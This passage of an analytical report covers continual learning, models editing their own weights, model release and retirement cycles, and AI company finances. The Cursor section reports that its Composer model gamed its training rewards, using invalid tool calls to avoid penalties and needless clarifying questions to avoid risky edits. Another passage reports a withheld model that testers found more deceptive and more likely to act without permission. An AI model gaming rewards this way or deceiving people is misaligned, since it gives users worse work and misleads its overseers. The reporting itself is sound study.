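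In November 2026, researchers tried leaving out the training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights a record of its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and change its own weights. One of the tools it could use was

W ← W − α·u·uᵀ·W

which weakens, by the share α, whatever the matrix W contributes along a direction u in the model's internal state. The model looked for a direction that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space, edited the weights along it, and tested the edited version against the original on the same problems.

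Eight sessions ended with a check on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It increased one internal setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type.

Most of the gain seems to come from finishing answers rather than from better mathematics. In one example, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit, while the edited model answered correctly. This is useful, but it's closer to repairing a fault than to learning a job. Each of the eight sessions also started from the original weights, so they didn't build on one another.

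Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did let the edits accumulate. In each of five rounds, a 27-billion-weight model proposed eight edits. The system tested them on 500 problems that the model could not see and added the best one to the model if it helped. Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 other problems, not used to choose the edits, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or about seven problems. The smaller gain is the fairer measure, because repeatedly choosing the best of eight edits on the same problems favours edits that scored well partly by luck. The last round produced no improvement. Each round needed up to about 20,000 answers to test and guide the edits, so the method needs less training but a lot of inference.

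It is also unclear how much the models understand what they are changing. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion weights raised its score on school mathematics about fivefold, so it must have started at 20% or less. A search through random edits did equally well on that test, but worse on a harder one. Many of the edits the model kept made it worse.

### Which method suits which kind of change

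*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested all eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Two methods rewrite the model's instructions or notes and leave the weights alone. Two use ordinary training or self-distillation. Two learn from attempts, either by GRPO or from pairs of better and worse answers. The last two are test-time training and a method that compresses documents into a small trainable store. The researchers changed the world in four ways:

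| What changes | Methods that did well | Methods that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects arrive in turn | Self-distillation | Rewritten instructions |
| Facts change | GRPO | Self-distillation, on noisy data |
| A weak trend drifts over the years | Self-distillation, compressed documents | GRPO, rewritten instructions |
| An agent builds on its own earlier actions | Notes, ordinary training | None tested did well on long chains |

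The model learned three new subjects in order, first using software tools, then answering finance questions, then answering biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Rewriting the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

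To test how well models keep up with changing facts, the researchers used four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. A model had to learn the facts that had changed without getting worse on those that hadn't. GRPO gained 6.2 points in the second period, the largest gain of any method that changes the weights, and did not reduce performance on unchanged facts. Self-distillation cut the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions gave the highest score on changed facts, but that score was only 0.24 at best, and performance on unchanged facts also fell.

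Much of that damage came from bad data, since many Wikipedia edits change formatting rather than facts. When the researchers removed such edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, self-distillation no longer harmed the stable facts, though it learned almost none of the new ones either. GRPO still did well. Each period had only 50 test questions on the changed facts, so a 6.2-point gain is about three questions, and the direction of the gain is more reliable than its size.

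The share-price task shows the effect of noisy reward. Training covered annual reports from 2015 to 2020, about 500 a year, and after each year the researchers tested the model on the other years. GRPO got worse on both past and future years because it reinforced guesses that happened to be right. Self-distillation kept its accuracy on past years at about 50% and reached about 62% on future ones. But by the end only one future year was left to test, with 50 reports, and pure guessing would sometimes reach 62% on so few.

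The agent tests used a working imitation of Gmail, in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Keeping notes raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Ordinary training raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0% on the same chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The smaller model learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, not its own, so this was closer to teaching before release than to learning on the job. The researchers did not test GRPO or self-distillation on these chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues' study partly fills that gap, because its agents learned only from their own attempts. Most of the improvement in that study came from the records in the context.

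No method did well on every kind of change. GRPO needs a reliable way to check answers, and self-distillation preserves old knowledge so strongly that it can be slow to replace a fact. A company would have to know which kind of change it faced before choosing a method, and a single product may face all four kinds in a week.

### What separate weights cost to run

Each training stage in that comparison took at most an hour on eight chips, which is about $16 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. A small update to a model of this size is therefore cheap, but running a different model for each user afterwards is expensive.

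To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If it is handling 100 requests at once, it can read the weights once and use them for all 100, so companies process requests in batches. Requests that need different weights can't share the reading. Let W be the size of the main weights, A the size of one user's adapter and n the number of requests in a batch. Suppose that the model has 70 billion weights (140 gigabytes), that a rank-32 adapter for it takes 1.1 gigabytes, and that the company rents two Nvidia H200 chips at $4 an hour each, which can read about 9,600 gigabytes a second between them. With 100 requests at a time:

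| Arrangement | Memory read per token | Amount | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | W/n | 1.4 GB | $0.32 |
| Shared weights, private adapters | W/n + A | 2.5 GB | $0.58 |
| A full private copy for each user | W | 140 GB | $32 |

So private adapters cost a little under twice as much as one shared model, while full private copies cost 100 times as much. The real gap is probably smaller on a busy server, because reading weights is only part of the work and the chips' calculating speed also limits large batches. It is probably larger for a private copy that sits idle most of the day.

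Memory is another limit. A hundred such adapters take up 110 gigabytes. Together with the main weights, they nearly fill both chips and leave little room for requests. A company would have to keep most adapters in cheaper storage and load each one when its user returned. Zhang and Li did something similar, loading candidate adapters onto seven running copies of one shared model. A firm whose employees all use the same adapter would do better, because requests from several of them could share it in a batch.

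Some of the edits that Fan and colleagues' model made would suit this arrangement. An edit along a single direction is a rank-1 adapter, so it would need about 3% of the space per matrix that a rank-32 adapter needs. They point out that their edits add nothing to the cost of each answer, but this is true only if every user gets the same edited model. Private weights of any kind would also add to the cost of safety testing.

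As with the firm's manual in the earlier example, a customer who sends enough requests about the same work might save money by training an adapter instead of putting records in the context each time, if the adapter learned as much from the experience. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, the adapter learned less.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. The largest models whose weights the researchers changed were in the self-editing experiments and had 27 billion weights. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a guide for developers, shows how to train a rank-64 adapter on a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, but the guide is not evidence that the method keeps working after hundreds of updates.

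Much larger models, such as Kimi K2, might learn more easily because they probably have more spare capacity. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a model with 2 billion weights made no edit to itself, models with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves, and one with 27 billion succeeded. They concluded that the ability emerges with scale. This is less convincing because the much smaller model in *Self-WSP* also improved, though it kept many bad edits.

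Making a model larger does not improve the experience it learns from. A single user comment is still short, and a misleading reward is still misleading. Larger models may also be better at using notes and records, which would make it harder for weight updates to outperform those methods.

The experiments were short as well. Lin and colleagues taught their model 1,000 facts and 1,824 Wikipedia passages in separate tests. The other language-model studies covered a few subjects, a few years of company reports, a few months of edits or a few dozen tasks in each setting. In Wang and colleagues' study, the damage from self-distillation became obvious only after several stages, so a method that looks stable over three updates may not be stable over three hundred. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, argues that lasting learning through weights may be closer than most people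 assume. That may be true of facts, where sparse updates already prevent most of the forgetting in a small model. The published experiments offer much weaker support for skills, although the coding tool Cursor already updates a model from its customers' live use.

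## How often models in use are updated and replaced

Unlike Cursor, most companies sell frozen models and replace them with new ones, and they publish enough dates for an outsider to work out how often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and Google's model documentation state knowledge cutoffs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's release notes for software developers give most of the other dates.

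| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Months between | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | None announced |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 | Not before November 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | Not before September 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | Not before June 2027 |
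| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 | Not before February 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 2 | 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some subjects | 13 August 2026 | 4 or 18 | Replaced 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 10 | 9 March 2026 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | – | 2 April 2026 | – | None, since anyone can keep a copy |

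The gap is the time from the end of the cutoff month to the release. The release dates for Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 are inferred by assuming that each model came out exactly a year before Anthropic's earliest retirement date for it, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did.

### On sale already out of date

Every model in the table with a known cutoff was released at least two months after that date. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because post-training, testing and setting up servers all come after pretraining. A company may also delay a finished model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after deciding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems.

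However, Google was probably not competing mainly on fresh knowledge when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro for details of the training data. Google (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff as January 2025, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was presumably about 13 months behind when it came out in February 2026. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same cutoff, so its knowledge was ten weeks older at release.

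Anthropic seems to place some value on keeping its models' knowledge current. It has stated knowledge cutoffs for 14 models released between September 2025 and November 2026, and they share only five dates: July 2025, August 2025, January 2026, May 2026 and June 2026. On average, a model with a newer cutoff went on sale every twelve weeks. Under the earlier cost model, a company that could refresh its model's knowledge for $5 million would do so about every six weeks. By the square-root formula, waiting twice as long implies that a refresh costs four times as much, or that staleness costs the company a quarter as much. Either is plausible, since repeating post-training and testing makes a refresh more expensive, and search removes much of the harm from staleness. But Anthropic also meant each of those models to be better than the last, so the twelve-week interval is at best a rough guide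 to how much it worries about outdated knowledge.

An update can also cover only some subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warns that the model's knowledge reaches March 2026 in some subjects but stops at January 2025 in others. This is consistent with training an older model on newer data of certain kinds, though the document doesn't describe the training.

### What ends a model's life

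Companies switch models off long before the models stop working. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, its flagship for just over three months, on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release. It will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, after 21 months. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months. Google switched off the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro after less than four months, and it began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks after 3.7 came out.

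Companies cite limited computing capacity as a reason for retiring or restricting older models. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, but keeps their weights and hopes to offer them to the public again one day. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. In September 2026 Google limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users, again to save capacity, but said that it was not retiring those models. A chip that holds an old model's weights for a few customers can't serve a popular new model at the same time, even if the old model's knowledge is up to date.

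Resellers can stop offering a model before its developer retires it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from a German IT company that sells access to many developers' models, gave Claude Fable 5 an end date of 30 November 2026, more than six months before the earliest date on which Anthropic will retire it. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 had the same end date, with GLM 5.3 as the suggested replacement. A customer with its own chips can keep running GLM 5.2 indefinitely, which nobody outside Anthropic will be able to do with Fable 5.

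Retirement can also destroy training that a customer paid for. OpenAI lets some businesses train their own versions of its models (fine-tuning), and these versions shut down along with the original model. A business with its own version of GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January 2027. It had three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The business can't easily fine-tune a newer model either, because OpenAI's self-service platform will accept no new training jobs after 6 January. It has to start again because OpenAI needed the chips, though it may have been satisfied with the model's knowledge and had no interest in a rival's model.

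### Several releases from one base model

Google DeepMind says which earlier model each new one is built on. It built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and, according to *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash. In July 2026 it also released a robot-control model, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash with extra training data about physical tasks (Google DeepMind, 2026).

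These steps can be quick and still bring large gains. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed 3.6 Flash by 23 days, and 3.8 Flash came 20 days after that. In Google DeepMind's tests, 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on long software tasks, up from 48.6% for 3.6 Flash, and 14.9% on a hard set of general tasks for agents, up from 5.4%. Its score on reading scientific charts fell from 85.2% to 84.5%. Google DeepMind attributes the improvement in 3.7 to better algorithms for reasoning, which suggests new post-training. But the phrase "based on" could cover any kind of retraining that starts from existing weights.

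Developers seem to pretrain a new base much less often. Google first mentioned Gemini 4 on 21 July, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), and Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* described its pretraining run as under way. Google released the first Gemini 4 model in October, 11 months after Gemini 3 Pro. In between, it released eight other general-purpose models in the Gemini 3 family, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. These eight may not all have come from one base, because the Flash and Flash-Lite models are cheaper and probably smaller, and a smaller model may have had its own pretraining run.

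For Anthropic and OpenAI, the evidence that different models share a base is circumstantial. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have a January 2026 cutoff, but that doesn't show that they share a base, because a company can train several models on the same body of text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four models with a June 2026 cutoff at prices from $0.10 to $10 per million input tokens. These models almost certainly differ in size, so they can't all share a base.

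Short intervals between releases are also weak evidence that a new model reuses an earlier pretrained base. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates GPT-6 Sol to 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. A week is too short to pretrain a frontier model, since Ai2 needed 47 days for the far smaller Olmo 3 base. But OpenAI could have been training both models in parallel for months. Outsiders can say only that confirmed reuse is common wherever developers disclose it.

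OpenAI also offers developers a name, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. It switched the name to a new model in June, August and October 2026. Each time, customers who used the name began receiving a different frozen model.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor has shortened that interval to hours. Its product is a code editor with an AI agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request, and one of the models behind the agent is Cursor's own, called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it on live use (RL is short for reinforcement learning):

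1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to customers, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Software collects billions of tokens of these exchanges and turns them into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to change the weights to earn more reward, then changes them. It updates all the weights, not just an adapter.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' coding sessions.
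5. If no score has fallen significantly, Cursor ships the new version to customers, and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

Cursor trains its coding model with live customers because users are hard to simulate. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which can copy a computer very closely. It is much harder to simulate a person who gives vague instructions and then changes her mind, and a model trained with simulated users learns the simulation's errors.

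Fast updates also have a technical purpose. Reinforcement learning works best when the attempts come from the same version of the model that is being trained. With week-old data, training would be correcting the behaviour of a version that had since been replaced. Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that each update needs a large batch of exchanges. This is the problem of telling a 55% method from a 50% one, and Cursor deals with it by collecting a large volume of feedback. A company with a thousand customers could copy the software but would have to wait much longer for enough feedback.

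Cursor measured the gains on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different customers different versions and compares the results. With the updated version, the agent's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often. Customers sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often and waited 10.3% less time for responses. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, but if these are relative changes and 800 of every 1,000 edits survived before the update, about 818 would survive after it. They also don't say how many rounds of updating produced the gains.

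Customers doing their own work are better judges than a benchmark in most respects, and small improvements matter in a product with so much use. However, the rewards measure something close to whether customers keep an edit, which is an imperfect sign of good code because they are as likely to keep an edit with an unnoticed security flaw as a sound one.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer learned to exploit faults in its training rewards. It edits files and runs commands by issuing instructions in a set format, known as tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

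The other case was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too often. The share of requests on which Composer edited anything would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

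Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Live users complain, and each complaint helps the company repair the reward. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of their examples it did not. The argument is strongest for faults that annoy people straight away, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. It hardly applies to flattery or hidden bugs, since users may reward both.

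The loop also does not solve the problem Patel cared about most, learning the habits of one workplace. All the feedback goes into one set of weights, so every customer gets the same update. This keeps Composer cheap to run and limits how much one user's odd habits affect everyone else. Cursor is looking at ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations, but it would then have to pay for separate weights or adapters.

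### Composer 2 and its borrowed base

Cursor updated Composer 1.5 several times a day but still replaced it. For the next major version, Cursor started from another developer's weights and went back to continued pretraining and a large new round of reinforcement learning.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor compared base models on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token. Moonshot AI had already trained the model on roughly 30 trillion tokens, and Cursor did not have to repeat any of that training.

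Cursor then continued pretraining on a mixture that was mostly code. It used passages of up to 32,000 tokens for most of the work and longer ones near the end, so that the model could handle large projects. To check whether this stage was worth the expense, the researchers gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code earned higher rewards, which suggests that reinforcement learning builds on what a model already knows and isn't a substitute for it.

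Composer 2 did its reinforcement learning in simulated versions of the Cursor editor, with the same tools that customers use. Cursor found that this training improved both the model's average attempt and the best of several attempts. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find, in which case only the average would have improved.

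Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, well above earlier versions of Composer, and 73.7 on a public test of fixing software in several programming languages. According to the report, its public scores were comparable to those of the best systems of the time. Cursor sold a competitive model without pretraining one from scratch, but it can do this only while others keep publishing strong weights. Moonshot AI therefore bears some of the cost of keeping Composer current.

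### Companies that train open models on their own data

Firms outside the AI industry have begun to do the same. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes six companies that take an existing model, continue pretraining it on their own documents and then train it to use their software. Cisco trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens about computer security. ByteDance wanted a model specialized in online shopping, and Reddit one for moderating its forums. These companies had generally tried something easier first.

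C3 AI, which makes business software, has a proprietary programming system that appears nowhere in public training data. Commercial models that could look up the documentation passed only 11% of C3's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response then took about two minutes. This is some of the clearest evidence that search and tools can leave a gap when a model lacks knowledge of a private way of working rather than a published fact.

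Lorica's fullest example is Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information as well as news. It first tried LoRA adapters, which improved the model on the target tasks but made it worse at others. It then built a model called Thomson, which is based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.5, according to the news article *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. The company continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, drawn largely from its legal and news archives. Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project took about two years, about 30 scientists and engineers, and roughly $40 million.

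The final run was therefore about 1% of the bill. Most of the money went on people, infrastructure and earlier trials, much as final runs used a minority of the computing for Olmo 3. A firm that already has the team and tests can easily afford another run, but keeping the team is expensive, at an average of $20 million a year.

Thomson Reuters has changed the base model of Thomson many times and plans to keep changing it as better open-weight models appear (Thomson Reuters, 2026). C3 AI is on its fifth generation of models for the same reason. Neither firm says it retrains to add newer facts, which its databases can supply. Even if Thomson learned perfectly from every lawyer who used it, it would still be built on last year's Qwen and lack the improvements in newer base models.

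It is less clear how much the firm gains. Thomson Reuters says its early results contradict the common assumption that a strong general model needs only the right documents, but it is selling the trained model, Thomson. Its own legal assistant, CoCounsel, uses Thomson for only 5% to 10% of its work, mainly reading large numbers of contracts. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do much of the rest. The trained model seems worthwhile when there is a lot of similar work that a specialist can do more cheaply.

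Few firms let a model keep changing after release. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups that help AI products learn from use, but finds that updating products through notes and revised instructions is spreading much faster than changing the weights. Before a business lets the weights change routinely, it needs to know that it can keep out bad feedback, preserve the model's old abilities and undo an update.

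### Why companies release when they do

Companies mostly don't publish the reasons for their release dates. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in eight days. According to Last Week in AI (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 90 minutes after Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A need to update the models' knowledge is unlikely to explain releases so close together. Rivalry is the obvious explanation, though it may have decided only the hour of release, with the training planned long before.

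Safety decisions also affect when models are released, though release dates sometimes don't show this. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because testers found it more deceptive and more likely to act without permission. Someone counting releases would see only a slower pace in OpenAI's most expensive line of models, which could just as well mean that the line had less need of updates.

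Several motives could explain the same release dates. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks, and it was more capable and had a cutoff five months later than Fable 5's. A company worried about either staleness or its rivals would have made that change. Zhang and colleagues' model of releases also produces regular new versions, even when nothing in the world changes.

Developers sometimes release a better model without any newer knowledge. Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same cutoff as 3.7 Flash, and Opus 4.6 has the same cutoff as Opus 4.5. The desire for a better model was enough to prompt these releases. No model in the table had newer knowledge as its only improvement, so the table has no example of staleness alone prompting a release.

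## What company accounts show about the cost of new models

Release dates and company accounts together show how often companies replace their models and what the replacements cost. OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 reached the press in June 2026, and Anthropic published its own in October, shortly before it sold shares to the public. The heads of both companies have suggested that a model earns back its cost before a better one replaces it, and outsiders can now check this.

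### Each model as its own company

Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the claim to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In Amodei's example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company also trains a successor for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the next one.

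| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each finished model earned twice what it cost, but the company's losses kept growing. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," Amodei said in another interview, reported by The Decoder. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) attributes much the same view to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

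A little algebra shows when the losses would end. Let C be last year's training bill, m what each dollar of it earns this year, and g the factor by which training spending grows from one year to the next. The company earns mC and spends gC, so

yearly result = (m − g)C

In the example m is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses eight dollars for every dollar it spent on training the year before. It makes a profit once g falls below m. Amodei described two ways this could happen. Models might become so large that nobody can build bigger ones, which would leave the company with a large and very profitable business. Or models might stop improving, in which case the last big investment would be wasted and the business would go back to its earlier size.

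Even in the favourable outcome, where g settles at 1, the company has to keep retraining for ever. It spends $10 billion a year on a new model and keeps $10 billion of the $20 billion it earns, assuming each model sells for a full year. If a rival forces the company to replace a model after six months, that model earns only $10 billion, which just covers the cost of training it.

Amodei mentioned the cost of inference but left it out of his calculation. If inference takes half of the revenue, the first model has $100 million left from its $200 million, which only covers its training cost. Dubach also questions whether customers would keep paying twice the training cost as that cost rises tenfold, and notes that an open-weight model of similar quality might appear within six months.

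### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested the claim on GPT-5 because it had the best public figures. OpenAI doesn't publish results by model, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its leading product, from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 arrived on 11 December.

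In that time OpenAI took in about $6 billion. Inference cost about $4 billion, somewhat under half of it for people who used ChatGPT for free. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff who ran the products cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before it paid for any research. It also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%.

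OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. At a gross profit of $2 billion every four months, it would need ten months to cover that spending, but GPT-5 had only four months.

The ten months depends on rounded figures, and Sevilla and colleagues give a likely range for the gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue). With their unrounded revenue of $6.1 billion over 127 days, the payback time changes as follows:

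| Assumption | Gross profit in the period | Research to recover | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures | $2.0 billion | $5 billion | 10 months |
| 30% margin | $1.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 12 months |
| 25% margin | $1.5 billion | $5.3 billion | 15 months |
| 45% margin | $2.7 billion | $5.3 billion | 8 months |

Even in the most favourable case, GPT-5 would have needed twice the time it had. All four rows assume that OpenAI would have kept earning at the same rate. Its revenue was growing, which would shorten the time needed, but some of that growth came from releasing better models.

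It's hard to say what GPT-5 cost to develop. The $5 billion covers research in the four months after the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025. Some of the work on o3 and its predecessor o1 probably went into GPT-5 too, and counting it would raise the figure. Some of the spending in those four months will also help to build GPT-6, and leaving out that share would lower it. It's also unclear whether to count failed experiments, which cost money but may have taught OpenAI nothing about GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues accept that any choice of what to count is arbitrary, but they are confident that GPT-5 did not recover its costs while it was the flagship.

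They also extended the period to include GPT-5.2. By the end of February 2026 the combined gross profit was around $4 billion, but GPT-5.2 had probably added at least $2 billion in research costs, bringing the total above $7 billion. OpenAI was earning about $700 million a month in gross profit by then, so it would have needed roughly four more months to cover those costs. A series of related models can therefore recover its costs even when a single model can't, provided customers stay.

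The method can't count what an old model earns after its successor appears. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5 to software developers for another year, but any such sales fall in a later model's period. The $6 billion also includes sales of GPT-4o and other older models. These errors go in opposite directions, and nobody can correct them unless OpenAI publishes revenue by model.

Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short run to competition, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. In the terms used earlier, this is obsolescence. Outdated knowledge had little to do with it. Gemini 3 Pro had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so customers probably didn't choose it for fresher facts.

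### When training costs reach the accounts

American accounting rules make companies deduct most research costs from profit when they incur them. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine, but an AI company normally can't do this with the cost of training a model.

Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion training a model from January to June, and from July the model earns $200 million a month in gross profit for a year. In the first calendar year the company reports $1.2 billion in gross profit, $1.2 billion in training costs and a profit of zero. In the second it reports a profit of $1.2 billion. If it could spread the training cost over the twelve months of sales, it would report $0.6 billion in each year. The total is the same, but the actual rule makes a company with growing training costs look worse, because it sets the cost of next year's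 larger model against sales of this year's smaller one. Amodei's argument is sound on this point. But to spread the cost, a company would have to guess how long each model will sell, and a guess of twelve months for GPT-5 would have been wrong by eight months.

The way a company obtains its chips also affects when their cost appears in its accounts. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service from firms such as Amazon and Google, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads those costs over time. A chip on a five-year lease may help train a dozen models and serve many more, so the quarterly charge for it is very little help in working out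 what any one of them cost.

### OpenAI in 2025

Journalist Ed Zitron first reported OpenAI's audited figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Where's Your Ed At), and the Financial Times confirmed them in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) lists the individual line items for 2025.

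| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 times |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 times |

The net loss was far bigger than the operating loss, mainly because of charges unrelated to running models. Cape Fear Advisors, in the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, attributes the difference to investors' notes and shares that OpenAI had to revalue as the company became worth more. Excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Asianet Newsable.

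Amodei's example can be applied to OpenAI by treating its 2024 research spending as the cost of developing what it sold in 2025. Revenue in 2025 was 1.7 times that spending, compared with a factor of two in his example. After the cost of revenue, OpenAI had $5.6 billion left, or 71 cents for each dollar of 2024 research, so m was about 0.7, while g was about 2.5. Part of OpenAI's 2025 loss came from building more expensive successors, which is consistent with Amodei's account, but the company also hadn't recovered its 2024 research spending. It may still do so, since it was using some of that research in 2026.

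The accounts also show that OpenAI spent 28% more on research in 2025 than the $15 billion Epoch AI had estimated. If the share spent in the four months before GPT-5 is unchanged, the estimate of what OpenAI had to recover rises to $6.7 billion.

The audited gross margin for the year is 43%, higher than the 30% that Sevilla and colleagues used, but the two figures probably measure different things. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025 and around $4 billion on free ones. The cost of paying users plus Microsoft's 20% share of revenue comes to $7.1 billion, close to the audited cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. The cost of free users is therefore probably counted under sales and marketing, which would help to explain why that line grew fivefold. With the higher research figure, GPT-5 would have needed about 11 months to pay for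 itself at the audited margin, and about 15 if the cost of free users is included.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's accounts come from its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives figures from the amended S-1, and the figures for earlier quarters are derived from the other reports.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Computing, for training and serving | Operating result |
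|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

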